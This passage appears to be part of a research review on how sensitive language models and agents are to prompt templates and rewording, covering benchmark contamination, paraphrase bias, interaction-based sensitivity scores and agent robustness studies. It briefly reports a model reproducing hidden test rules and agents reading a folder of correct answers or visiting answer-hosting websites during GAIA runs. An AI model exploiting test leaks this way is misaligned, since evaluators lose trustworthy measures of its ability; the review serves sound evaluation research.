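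Some scores have a bias built into their formula. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the original ones, and counts any result above 1 as 1. Noise can therefore lower a perfectly robust agent's score but not raise it. If both accuracies average 60% with independent noise of 5 points, such an agent scores about 0.95 on average instead of 1. The paper also measures consistency between identical runs, which helps show how much of a low score may be noise.

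### Questions and templates seen in training

The longer a test has been public, the more chances developers have had to train on it, by accident or on purpose. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four recent base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some then wrote other questions from the same test that were not in the prompt. The table shows the share of each test that a model reproduced in full, including the correct answer.

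| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |

Studies of template dependence have used all of these tests or subsets of them. The four models are all recent, so release date alone is a poor guide to exposure. But exposure can grow from one version to the next. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated what appeared to be rules from the hidden tests while solving 9 of 63 computer tasks, and its predecessor Kimi-K3 did so on one. An automatic judge made these counts.

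Exposure to test questions during training can raise or lower measured dependence. A model that has memorized a question's exact wording may fail when the wording changes, and so appear more dependent on it. Cohen-Inger and colleagues interpret the drops they found as a sign that models have adapted too closely to the test. But a drop is weak evidence of memorization. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and found that the models often answered a paraphrase correctly after failing the original, which memorizing the original would not explain.

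A model that has memorized an answer may get the question right under every template, and so look steadier than it is. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effect of memorization carries over to altered questions. The study took ten models that showed no sign of having seen five benchmarks, trained them on the test questions, and compared their marks before and after this training under each of 20 ways of altering the questions. None of the alterations was significantly better than the original questions at keeping marks unchanged across all five benchmarks. A small drop under rewording therefore doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the test.

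A model can also learn a test's usual layout without having seen the questions. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a score for detecting whether a model was trained on a dataset. Training on some MMLU questions raised this score on other MMLU questions, and modestly on different tests with a similar format and style. If the newer model was trained on the usual template, its results with that template will overstate its ability, and its results may vary more across templates than the older model's when the comparison includes unfamiliar ones.

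The best check for the effect of exposure to the questions is to use ones written after both models finished training. Where that isn't possible, researchers can report template dependence separately for questions with and without signs of exposure. To check for exposure to the template, they can test whether the usual template's advantage over the average of a random set is larger in the newer model.

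Testing many models for exposure raises the chance of a false alarm. *MathConstruct* (2025) compared 12 models on original and rephrased olympiad problems, and only o1-mini showed a gap, of 4.0 ± 3.6 points. Twelve tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm if they are independent. After correction for the number of tests, o1-mini's gap was no longer significant.

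### Who chose the templates, and for which model

Most studies use a language model to write paraphrases because human writers cost more. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's paraphrases may be easier than the original questions, since models tend to standardize language when they paraphrase and may find model-written text easier to handle. Tests would then understate how much models depend on the wording when humans write it. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) points out that results from model-written paraphrases reflect both the model that paraphrases and the model that answers, and suggests giving every tested model the same carefully checked paraphrases.

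Errors in the paraphrases have the opposite effect because they lower the scores of strong models most. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, human annotators agreed that a paraphrase meant exactly the same as the original question in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. If 5% of paraphrases were so faulty that no model could answer them, a model with 94% accuracy would lose 4.7 points and one with 60% would lose 3. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's average accuracy over the wordings was 4.3 points below its original score, and GPT-3.5's was 3.3 points below. Faulty paraphrases alone could produce a difference of that size, although the study's conclusions did not change when several judge models checked the paraphrases more strictly.

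A comparison favours the new model if researchers chose the templates because an old model failed on them. Suppose both models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across templates. The old model's score on the worst of twelve templates is then, on average, about 8 points below its mean. If the correlation between the two models' scores across templates is 0.2, the new model's score on that same template is only about 1.6 points below its own mean on average. The new model therefore looks much less sensitive to the template, even though its score on its own worst template is also about 8 points below its mean. A correlation of 0.2 is plausible, because it roughly matches the weak agreement that Sclar and colleagues found between LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B.

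The bias is probably smaller for broad kinds of rewording. Thakur and colleagues ranked 32 kinds by how many correct answers each made a model lose, and the rankings for different models had an average correlation of 0.77. Breaking a problem into a series of explicit questions made models lose 48.9% of their correct answers, and adding whitespace made them lose 11.7%.

Drawing templates at random from a defined family avoids selection bias, but the sample has to be large. With twelve templates, and assuming normally distributed scores, one model's standard deviation must be nearly twice the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With fifty templates, it only needs to be about a third larger.

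### Settings and hosted models

Users can now choose how much some models reason before answering. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which they describe as common because of the cost of computation. That setting could make a newer model look more dependent on the template than it is in normal use, while extra reasoning could make it look less dependent than an older model without that option. Running the newer model at two or more reasoning levels, including the default, would show how much the setting matters.

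Temperature can also bias the result. If the old model runs at 0 and the new one at a higher setting, the new model's scores will be noisier and therefore more spread out. Each model needs its own repeated runs at the setting under test.

Researchers can't see some of the conditions under which a hosted model runs. The provider may add its own hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the researcher's text, or replace the model without changing its name. If a study runs one template before such an update and another after it, the effect of the update will look like template dependence. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most providers' interfaces either don't let users fix the random seed or don't guarantee the same result after changes to the infrastructure.

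Running the templates in random order over the same few days spreads the effects of any change to the model across all of them. Repeating one fixed prompt at the start and end of the test can reveal a large shift. A hidden system prompt is harder to rule out from the outside. With open models, researchers can keep the model files and write the whole prompt themselves.

### A fair comparison

To test whether a new model depends less on the template, researchers could compare two dated versions from one developer, in the same size class. Both would answer the same 500 unpublished questions, hard enough that neither model scores above about 90%. Before seeing any results, the researchers would define a family of templates and draw fifty at random, including some that people wrote for real applications. *Know2Guess* (2026) uses a similar design on a smaller scale, with one standard prompt fixed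 in advance and three control prompts.

Each model would answer every question three times under every template, in random order, for a total of 150,000 replies from the two models. The researchers would save every reply, score it with an extraction rule and again with an LLM judge, and check a sample by hand. They would also report the share of replies in the requested format.

The analysis would subtract run-to-run noise from the spread of scores and from the flip rate, then compare the models in points and in log-odds. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers could repeatedly resample the questions and templates, using the same sample for both models each time. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing the exact templates and their number, the generation settings, the question order, and the rule for combining scores. Publishing these along with the saved replies and the dates of the model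 versions would let another team repeat the test when the next version appears.

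## Size, tuning and architecture as causes

A 2026 model usually differs from a 2023 model in more than age. It may be larger, tuned differently or built on a different architecture. If these differences explain why the best recent models depend less on the prompt template, a small new model may depend on it as much as a small old one.

Early results on size and tuning conflicted. Zhuo and colleagues found that larger models were more robust. Chatterjee and colleagues found that neither more parameters nor instruction tuning reliably lowered their sensitivity index, although adding a single worked example almost always did. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* points out that in Cao and colleagues' results, scores varied slightly more across phrasings for Llama-2-70B-chat (standard deviation 0.156) than for the 7B version (0.133).

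*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* covers 50 open models, which allows a much broader comparison. It measures how much changing the format disturbs a model's internal use of the question, even when the answer stays the same.

### Splitting a score into interactions

The method starts with the log-odds of the probability that the model gives to the correct option letter. The researchers hide some words of the question and options behind a placeholder, run the model again and record the new score. They repeat this for every combination of words. The interaction effect of a set of words $S$ is

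$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(S')$$

where $v(S')$ is the score when only the words in $S'$ are visible.

The paper's example is the sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green hand" means a beginner. For these two words the formula becomes

$$I_{\{\text{green, hand}\}}=v(\text{green, hand})-v(\text{green})-v(\text{hand})+v(\varnothing)$$

Suppose the rest of the sentence stays visible, and the score for the meaning "beginner" is 0.2 with both words hidden, 0.3 with only "green" visible, 0.5 with only "hand" visible and 2.0 with both visible. "Green" alone adds 0.1 and "hand" alone adds 0.3. Together they add another 1.4 (2.0 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.2) that neither word produces alone. The starting score and the three effects add up to 2.0.

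The formula makes the effects add up to the model's score for any function of the words, so the exact match is no evidence that the model works in these units. The strongest 3% to 5% of the effects reproduced the scores closely, which is better evidence. The full method also includes effects that appear when any one of several words is visible, such as "terrible" or "awful" in a restaurant review.

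The words of the template always stay visible. The researchers compare the effects under two templates. In one example, the question was which of four animals does not lay eggs. A small format change barely altered the combined effect of "lay" and "eggs" (0.62 to 0.61), but it moved the combined effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

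To summarize such changes, the study defines Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS). It scales the effects so that the strongest has size 1. If an interaction has effect $a$ under one template and $b$ under the other, its relative change is

$$\frac{|a-b|}{(|a|+|b|)/2}$$

IPS averages this number over all interactions stronger than 0.1 under at least one of the two templates, then over template pairs and questions. An unchanged effect scores 0, one that doubles scores 0.67, and one that reverses sign scores 2.

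The models' values ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.268 is high, since an effect that keeps its sign has to change by a factor of about four and a half to reach it. Weak interactions contribute to these high values. An effect that drops from 0.11 to 0.01 scores 1.67, although it hardly matters for the answer. However, the choice of 0.1 as the cut-off made little difference to the ranking, since the rankings across 16 cut-offs between 0.05 and 0.20 had an average correlation of 0.99.

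### What made models steadier

The study presented questions from ARC and MMLU in five templates that differed in capitalization, colons and option markers. No model family did best throughout, so the researchers looked for comparisons between models that differed mainly in one respect.

Instruction tuning lowered IPS in 14 of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models. The median reduction was about 0.08. The exception was OLMoE-7B, whose IPS rose from 1.711 to 1.723.

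Larger models also tended to have lower IPS values. Among the seven tuned Qwen2.5 models, IPS fell with each increase in size, from 1.684 at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.268 at 72 billion. But OLMo-2 hardly improved between 7 billion (1.629) and 32 billion (1.623).

For the Llama-2 chat models, IPS fell from 1.691 at 7 billion parameters to 1.433 at 70 billion, whereas the variation that Cao and colleagues measured rose slightly. The type of prompt change may not explain the conflict, because larger models also had lower IPS on paraphrased and reordered instructions. A more likely reason is that IPS concerns the probability of a single token, while Cao and colleagues judged the quality of whole replies.

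The third comparison was between dense and mixture-of-experts models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every input. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each input through only a few of them, so the model needs less computation than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. To control for size, the study paired mixture-of-experts models with dense models that use a similar number of parameters for each input.

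| Mixture-of-experts model (active parameters) | IPS on ARC | Dense model | IPS on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE chat (2.7 billion) | 1.665 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.606 |
| OLMoE-7B (1 billion) | 1.714 | OLMo-1B | 1.632 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B base (3 billion) | 1.642 | Qwen3-4B base | 1.568 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B instruct (3 billion) | 1.580 | Qwen3-4B instruct | 1.483 |

The dense model had the lower IPS in all four pairs, on both MMLU and ARC. The pairs aren't perfectly matched, since three of the dense models were slightly larger and one came from a later generation. Mixtral-8x7B did have a lower IPS than the dense Mistral-7B, but it uses 13 billion parameters at a time instead of 7 billion. After instruction tuning, both had an IPS of 1.631.

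The researchers suggest that changing the template may lead the router to choose different experts for the same question. If they are right, developers who adopt this design to save computation may lose some of the consistency across templates that they gain from size or tuning. The loss need not be large. The accuracy of DeepSeek V3, also a mixture-of-experts model, varied by only 4.5 points across formats in tests by Seleznyov and colleagues.

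Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered IPS in every model tested, and for most models the first example helped most. The prompts with examples also included an instruction to reply only with a letter, which the five basic templates did not, so part of the first example's apparent benefit may come from that instruction. Examples do not always make accuracy steadier. Padding reduced Llama 3.1-70B's accuracy more when the prompt contained examples than when it did not.

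### Old and new models of the same size

If being newer made models less sensitive to the prompt template, newer models should have lower sensitivity scores than older ones of the same size. The detailed scores in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* allow this comparison for three generations of tuned Qwen models.

| Parameters | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
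| 0.5 to 0.6 billion | 1.669 | 1.684 | 1.668 |
| 1.5 to 1.7 billion | 1.477 | 1.676 | 1.639 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 1.368 | 1.565 | 1.499 |
| 14 billion | – | 1.454 | 1.425 |
| 32 billion | – | 1.430 | 1.406 |
| 72 billion | 1.304 | 1.268 | – |

Qwen2.5 was less steady than Qwen2 at three of the four sizes they share. Qwen3 was steadier than Qwen2.5 at all five shared sizes, but by no more than 0.07, and three of those Qwen3 models are slightly larger than their Qwen2.5 counterparts. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2 is by far the steadiest of the three.

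In other model families, IPS fell from 1.691 for Llama-2-7B-Chat to 1.473 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, close to the value for the much larger Llama-2-70B-Chat. But it rose from 1.587 to 1.629 between the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

Comparing base and tuned models shows where these changes came from.

| Model | Base | Tuned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.716 | 1.691 | 0.025 |
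| Llama-3-8B | 1.655 | 1.473 | 0.182 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.578 | 1.368 | 0.210 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.555 | 1.499 | 0.056 |

In both the Llama and Qwen families, the newer base model was only a little steadier than the older one. Most of the difference between generations appeared after tuning, which steadied Llama 3 much more than Llama 2, but Qwen3 much less than Qwen2. A newer tuning method can therefore help or hurt. Differences in tuning may also explain why padding affected Llama 3.3-70B less than Llama 3.1-70B, which is the same size.

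Some of the differences between generations may come from the placeholder used to hide words. It affects every interaction, and it varied between models depending on which special tokens each one had. The tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 shared a placeholder, so it cannot explain the rise from 1.368 to 1.565.

### Different interactions, same answer

When a change of template altered the answer, about half of the important interactions changed sign. Another 43% to 47% kept their sign but more than doubled or shrank by more than half. Only 3% to 7% stayed similar. Most interactions also changed sign or changed greatly in size even when the answer stayed the same.

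This doesn't mean the answer was close to changing. Suppose two interactions support the correct option with effects of 1.5 and 0.5 under one template, and 0.5 and 1.5 under another. Both have changed threefold, but their total is still 2.0. Even a change in the total changes the answer only if another option overtakes the chosen one.

Across models, a higher IPS went with less consistent answers. But that correlation doesn't show that internal shifts can predict inconsistency on a particular question. To test this, researchers could measure the shifts between two templates and see whether they predict which answers change under a third.

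The result also depends on the internal measure used. The study compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, under different templates. Tuned models had a smaller distance between final hidden states in only nine of 15 pairs, compared with 14 of 15 for IPS. The researchers concluded that distance was the less reliable measure, partly because they considered it generally accepted that tuned models are steadier. Chatterjee and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption.

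### How distance between prompts can change an answer

The distance between hidden states is central to another explanation. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the part of the model after a given layer as a function. Its input is the hidden state $h$, and its output is the log-probability of the next token $y$. If two templates produce hidden states $h_0$ and $h_1$, with $\Delta h=h_1-h_0$, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in output by a straight line:

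$$\Delta\log\pi(y)\approx\nabla\log\pi(y\mid h_0)^\top\Delta h$$

The gradient $\nabla\log\pi$ shows how strongly the log-probability responds to a small change in each number in the hidden state. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the approximate change can't exceed the length of the gradient times the distance between the hidden states:

$$|\Delta\log\pi(y)|\le\|\nabla\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\|\cdot\|\Delta h\|$$

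Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using the 12 templates from *ProSA*. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between hidden states grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset the growing distance, so the bound rose. An image classifier they trained for comparison brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They concluded that language models are sensitive because they push prompts with the same meaning apart.

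The mathematics doesn't establish that conclusion, because the bound gives the largest possible change and the actual change may be much smaller. For example, with a gradient of (3, 0) and a difference of (0, 4), the bound is 12 but the predicted change is 0. The distances also can't be compared directly with those for the image classifier, where Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is only possible without that scaling, and it may have grown partly because the vectors became longer.

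Liu and Chu provide more direct evidence from an intervention. They ran a model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from another prompt with the same meaning, and let the model finish. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in log-probability between the two prompts was 2.49 before the replacement, about a twelvefold difference in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers lowered it to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, about a twofold difference in probability. The difference fell in all 11 models.

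The intervention shows that much of the template's effect comes through the difference between hidden states. But copying the state should reduce the effect somewhat in any case, because it makes the two runs more alike, and a later copy leaves fewer layers in which they can diverge. The intervention also doesn't show that models with smaller distances between hidden states are less affected by the template in normal use.

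Liu and Chu also found that the template usually explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. The exceptions were two of the oldest and smallest models, GPT2-small and GPT2-medium. This doesn't establish that newer models' answers depend more on the template, because a template that raises the raw scores of all tokens equally leaves their probabilities unchanged.

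### Training a model to ignore the template

If tuning accounts for much of the difference between generations, developers should be able to reduce template dependence on purpose, for example by training on several templates for each task. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* tested this approach with four base models, Llama3.2-1B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B. The models were trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others, whose tasks and templates were not used in training.

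The thesis first asked whether bad templates are bad for every question. It compared the spread over a whole dataset with the average gap between the best and worst template for each single question:

$$\rho=1-\frac{\text{spread over the dataset}}{\text{average gap per question}}$$

$\rho$ is 0 if one template is best for every question and another is worst for every question. $\rho$ averaged 54%, so the spread left out more than half of the variation on single questions. Choosing a better template for the whole dataset therefore cannot solve most of the problem.

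Different templates also conflicted during training. For each template, the training procedure calculates how each of the model's weights should change to make the correct answer more likely. For 57% of the weights in Llama3.2-1B, at least two templates produced changes in opposite directions. Averaging the changes across templates reduced their overall size by about a fifth.

To deal with this, the thesis introduced Prompt-TIES. It discards the smallest 20% of each template's changes. Then, for each weight, it finds whether the positive or negative changes have the larger total size, and averages only those. If the changes to one weight from five templates are +3, +2, +1, −1 and −2, and none is small enough to discard, the ordinary average is 0.6, while Prompt-TIES averages the three positive changes to get 2.

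On the two small models, Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variation in scores across templates for questions that the model could answer under at least one of them. The gap between the best and worst template over whole datasets shrank much less. Qwen3-0.6B also became more accurate than with any other training method, but Llama3.2-1B lost some accuracy. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, Prompt-TIES lost its advantage. The larger size may not be the cause, because those models were trained with LoRA, which adjusts small added components instead of all the weights.

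Consistent answers were not always correct. A manual check covered six questions on which Llama3.2-1B's answers had varied most after ordinary training on mixed templates. After Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template on four of the six questions, but one of those four answers was wrong. The method also needs more memory because it keeps a separate set of proposed changes for each template.

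The thesis also compared ways of arranging the templates in ordinary training. Mixing them all at random gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models but did not reliably make individual answers steadier. In a separate test on the two small models, answers became steadier as the number of training templates grew, though each extra template tended to help less.

Liu and colleagues found that GLM4-9B rarely solved a question in all four forms, which ranged from multiple choice to open question. They tested whether the variety or the amount of training mattered. Rewriting every training question in all four forms made the training set four times as large. Rewriting only 30% of the questions made it 1.9 times as large and often kept most of the benefit. Rewriting the questions on which the model had been least consistent worked better than rewriting a random selection. Extra training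 on multiple-choice questions alone mainly raised multiple-choice accuracy and sometimes made the model less consistent across forms.

Full training raised the share of questions that GLM4-9B solved in all four forms by about 62%. Among the questions it could solve in at least one form, the share solved in all four rose by only 35%. The rest of the gain came from questions the model could not solve in any form before.

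## Agents and applied tasks

In nearly all the tests so far, a model read one prompt and wrote one reply. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads a request, chooses an action such as opening a web page or changing a booking, reads the result, and continues until it has an answer or stops without one. The scaffold is the program that runs this loop, lists the available tools and carries out the chosen actions. A misreading at the first step can make all the later steps wrong, so wording could matter more for an agent than for a model that only picks an option.

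Rabanser and colleagues have come closest to a time series. They ran 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026), as agents on the same tasks. They reworded the users' requests but left the scaffold's fixed instructions alone, so their main result measures prompt sensitivity in the wider sense rather than template dependence. In a second test, they changed the layout of data and tools, which is closer to a format change.

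### The two benchmarks

GAIA consists of 165 questions with short factual answers. The agent may have to search the web, read a spreadsheet or run code. The easiest questions take one or two steps and the hardest take six or more. People typically get over 90% right. A program compares the agent's answer with the correct one and allows only small differences in format.

In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline. A second language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to move a flight. The agent has to question the customer, look up bookings and change them, all within the airline's rules. It succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state, so the phrasing of its replies doesn't affect the score directly. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

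For every task, GPT-4o wrote five new versions of the request. By default, these imitate a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations, missing capitals and sentence fragments. GPT-4o was instructed to keep all the original information, but its rewording sometimes changed the task. One original request was for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A new version begins, "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right? whats the population of paris". This version is easier because the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital.

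Rewording can also make a task harder. If a new version omits a detail about the answer's format, GAIA's strict comparison could reject a correct answer. The filter Rabanser and colleagues describe removed stray formatting and versions shorter than ten characters, so it would not catch these problems. On τ-bench, the simulated customer keeps the new style throughout the conversation. The study therefore tests a realistic mixture of typos and paraphrases, with an occasional change to the task.

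### Successive models compared

The study's measure, prompt robustness, is the capped ratio described earlier:

$$R_{\text{prompt}}=\min\left(\frac{A_{\text{reworded}}}{A_{\text{original}}},\,1\right)$$

An agent that solves 70% of the original tasks and 63% of the reworded ones scores 0.9, because its success rate is a tenth lower on the reworded tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues found that this score varied widely between models and that the latest ones generally improved modestly. The study's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists the individual scores, and Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists the scores on that test. These scores allow four comparisons between a model and a later one from the same line. The points lost on GAIA are calculated from the accuracy and the score.

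| Model | Release | GAIA accuracy | GAIA prompt robustness | Points lost on GAIA | τ-bench prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.69 | 14 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.88 | 10 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.82 | 9 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.73 | 9 | 0.87 |
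| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.91 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 68.5% | 0.77 | 16 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 73.3% | 0.96 | 3 | 0.84 |

This report matches scores to models by accuracy, which Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists for the Gemini models. For the two Opus models, it also uses Rabanser and colleagues' description of their calibration. It calculates the τ-bench scores of the Gemini and Opus models from averages over the two benchmarks, so these scores could be off by 0.01 or 0.02.

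The newer model scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, all except Claude Opus on τ-bench. On GAIA, three of the four gains are large, between 0.18 and 0.19. The fourth, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, is only 0.04, and it disappears when the loss is measured in points of accuracy, since the newer model lost about 11 points and the older one about 9. The newer model's loss was a smaller share of its successes only because it had more successes.

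The results are less consistent across all 15 models. On GAIA, the four models released in 2026 average 0.90 and the eleven older ones 0.79. On τ-bench, both groups average about 0.90, partly because some weak older models scored very high. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a score of 1.00 for the oldest model in the study, even though the model solved only 20.5% of the tasks. The same model scored 0.66 on GAIA.

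Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording hurts performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench because of how the tasks are structured. On τ-bench, an agent handling a refund request has few valid actions, however the customer phrases the request. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a research question can lead the agent to a different web search, and later steps can compound the error. This explanation fits the older models, which did much worse on GAIA than on τ-bench, but it fits the 2026 models less well because their averages on the two benchmarks are the same.

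### What the cap does to the score

Because of the cap, noise can lower a perfectly robust agent's score but not raise it, and the size of this bias depends on the model. If each of the two accuracies has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ around the same true accuracy $A$, the ratio has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma/A$, and the expected score is roughly

$$E[R_{\text{prompt}}]\approx 1-0.4\cdot\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{A}$$

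If two agents didn't depend on the prompt's wording and each had 3 points of noise, one with 20% accuracy would score 0.92 on average and one with 80% accuracy would score 0.98. Replacing the first with the second would raise the score by 0.06 entirely because of higher accuracy. Noisier agents also score lower, so a new model could score higher simply by being more repeatable.

The study includes what is needed to estimate this noise. Rabanser and colleagues ran the original tasks several times and calculated outcome consistency,

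$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ the share of runs in which the agent solved task $t$. A task that the agent always solves or always fails contributes 1, and one it solves half the time contributes 0. With $K$ runs per task, the share of tasks on which two identical runs get different marks is

$$F_{\text{repeat}}=\frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{1-C}{2}$$

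GPT-5.5 had a consistency of 0.60 on GAIA over five runs, which means that two identical runs disagreed on about a quarter of the questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.84, which means that two runs disagreed on about a tenth.

These are high rates for single answers, but much of the noise cancels out over 165 questions and several runs. If each accuracy is an average of five runs, the cap would lower GPT-5.5's score by only about 0.01 and Claude 3 Haiku's by about 0.03. Their actual shortfalls were 0.09 and 0.34. Noise therefore explains little of the low scores on GAIA, and it can't explain gains of 0.18 between generations.

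Noise matters more on τ-bench because there are only 26 tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and a prompt robustness of 0.872. These figures are consistent with 47 successes in 78 runs on the original requests and 41 in 78 on the reworded ones, which would mean three runs per task, not the five the paper describes. If so, six more successes on the reworded requests would have given GPT-5.2 the perfect robustness score reported in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. That gap could easily be chance, and so could the apparent decline from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7.

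Like other measures based on average accuracy, the score also misses flips between success and failure on individual tasks when they cancel out. If rewording makes some tasks easier, as in the Eiffel Tower example, those gains can offset losses on others. Flip rates corrected for noise would avoid both the cap and this cancellation.

### Broken tools and changed formats

Rabanser and colleagues gave the agents two other tests and scored them with the same capped ratio. In one, tools failed at random, with errors such as timeouts and refused connections. In the other, the format of the data and tools changed, so a field called "flight_number" might become "flightNumber", and "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM".

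Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or formats changed. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models scored at least 0.95 with failing tools, and all 15 scored at least 0.91 with changed formats. Their prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive because the models coped with real technical failures but not with a casually worded request.

The contrast is partly because the tool failures were mild. The program triggered a fault in 20% of calls, then made up to three attempts to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail in about 10% of these cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls ended in an error. An agent that made 20 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of meeting any error. Even so, GPT-5.2 scored only 0.62 on this test, far below the next model.

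The format test is more useful here. On GAIA, it also altered the question itself by putting words in lower case, adding "Please" and "Thank you", and writing dates differently. These changes are close to the format changes in earlier sections. They did little harm to any generation, with the four models from 2026 and the eleven older ones both averaging 0.98. For agents, the improvement since 2024 seems to be in handling loosely worded requests, because there was almost no room to improve on format.

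The high scores on these two tests also support the earlier noise estimate. If run-to-run variation had caused the low prompt scores on GAIA, it should have lowered the other two scores as well.

### Limits of the agent study

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved far less than accuracy over 24 months. Their overall reliability score combines robustness to wording with consistency between runs, tolerance of faults and formats, and how well an agent predicts its own success, so it doesn't show on its own whether sensitivity to wording changed. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA, although both coped much better with reworded requests. For Opus, prompt robustness rose from 0.77 to 0.96, but the overall score went from 0.85 to 0.84, mainly because the newer model was worse at judging whether its answers were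 correct.

The final version of the study fixed three leaks on GAIA. Agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, the names of attached files revealed which benchmark was running, and agents sometimes went straight to websites that hosted the answers. Like memorized answers, such leaks can make an agent seem more robust than it is. The figures above reflect these fixes, but those in the earlier edition, which covered 14 models and 18 months, do not. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* summarizes that earlier edition.

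Rabanser and colleagues list further limitations of their study. Its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the choice of measures is partly subjective. Running agents at temperature 0 may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and another might have produced a different pattern.

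In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), changing only the scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by up to 28 points. The paper tested five models, including Claude Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, on the two easier levels of GAIA. Each model ran in three scaffolds: one alternated between reasoning and acting, one made a plan and then carried it out, and one divided planning, acting and rating among several agents. The questions stayed the same, with three attempts at each.

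A scaffold contains fixed instructions, much like a prompt template, but it also determines the procedure the model follows, so the 28 points are not a spread between equivalent templates. They do show that a current model's score can depend heavily on the scaffold, even when rewording the request lowers the score by only a few points. Nobody has yet tested whether newer models are less affected by the choice of scaffold.

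### Marking essays

In applied work, the people who design a prompt usually vary its content as well as its wording. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 153 psychology essays from three British universities. Human examiners had already marked the essays on a percentage scale. The prompts varied in three respects, with three options for each:

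- The marking criteria were absent, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full marking scheme for the assignment.
- Information about the usual distribution of marks was absent, present, or present with a warning that language models tend to give marks too close to the average.
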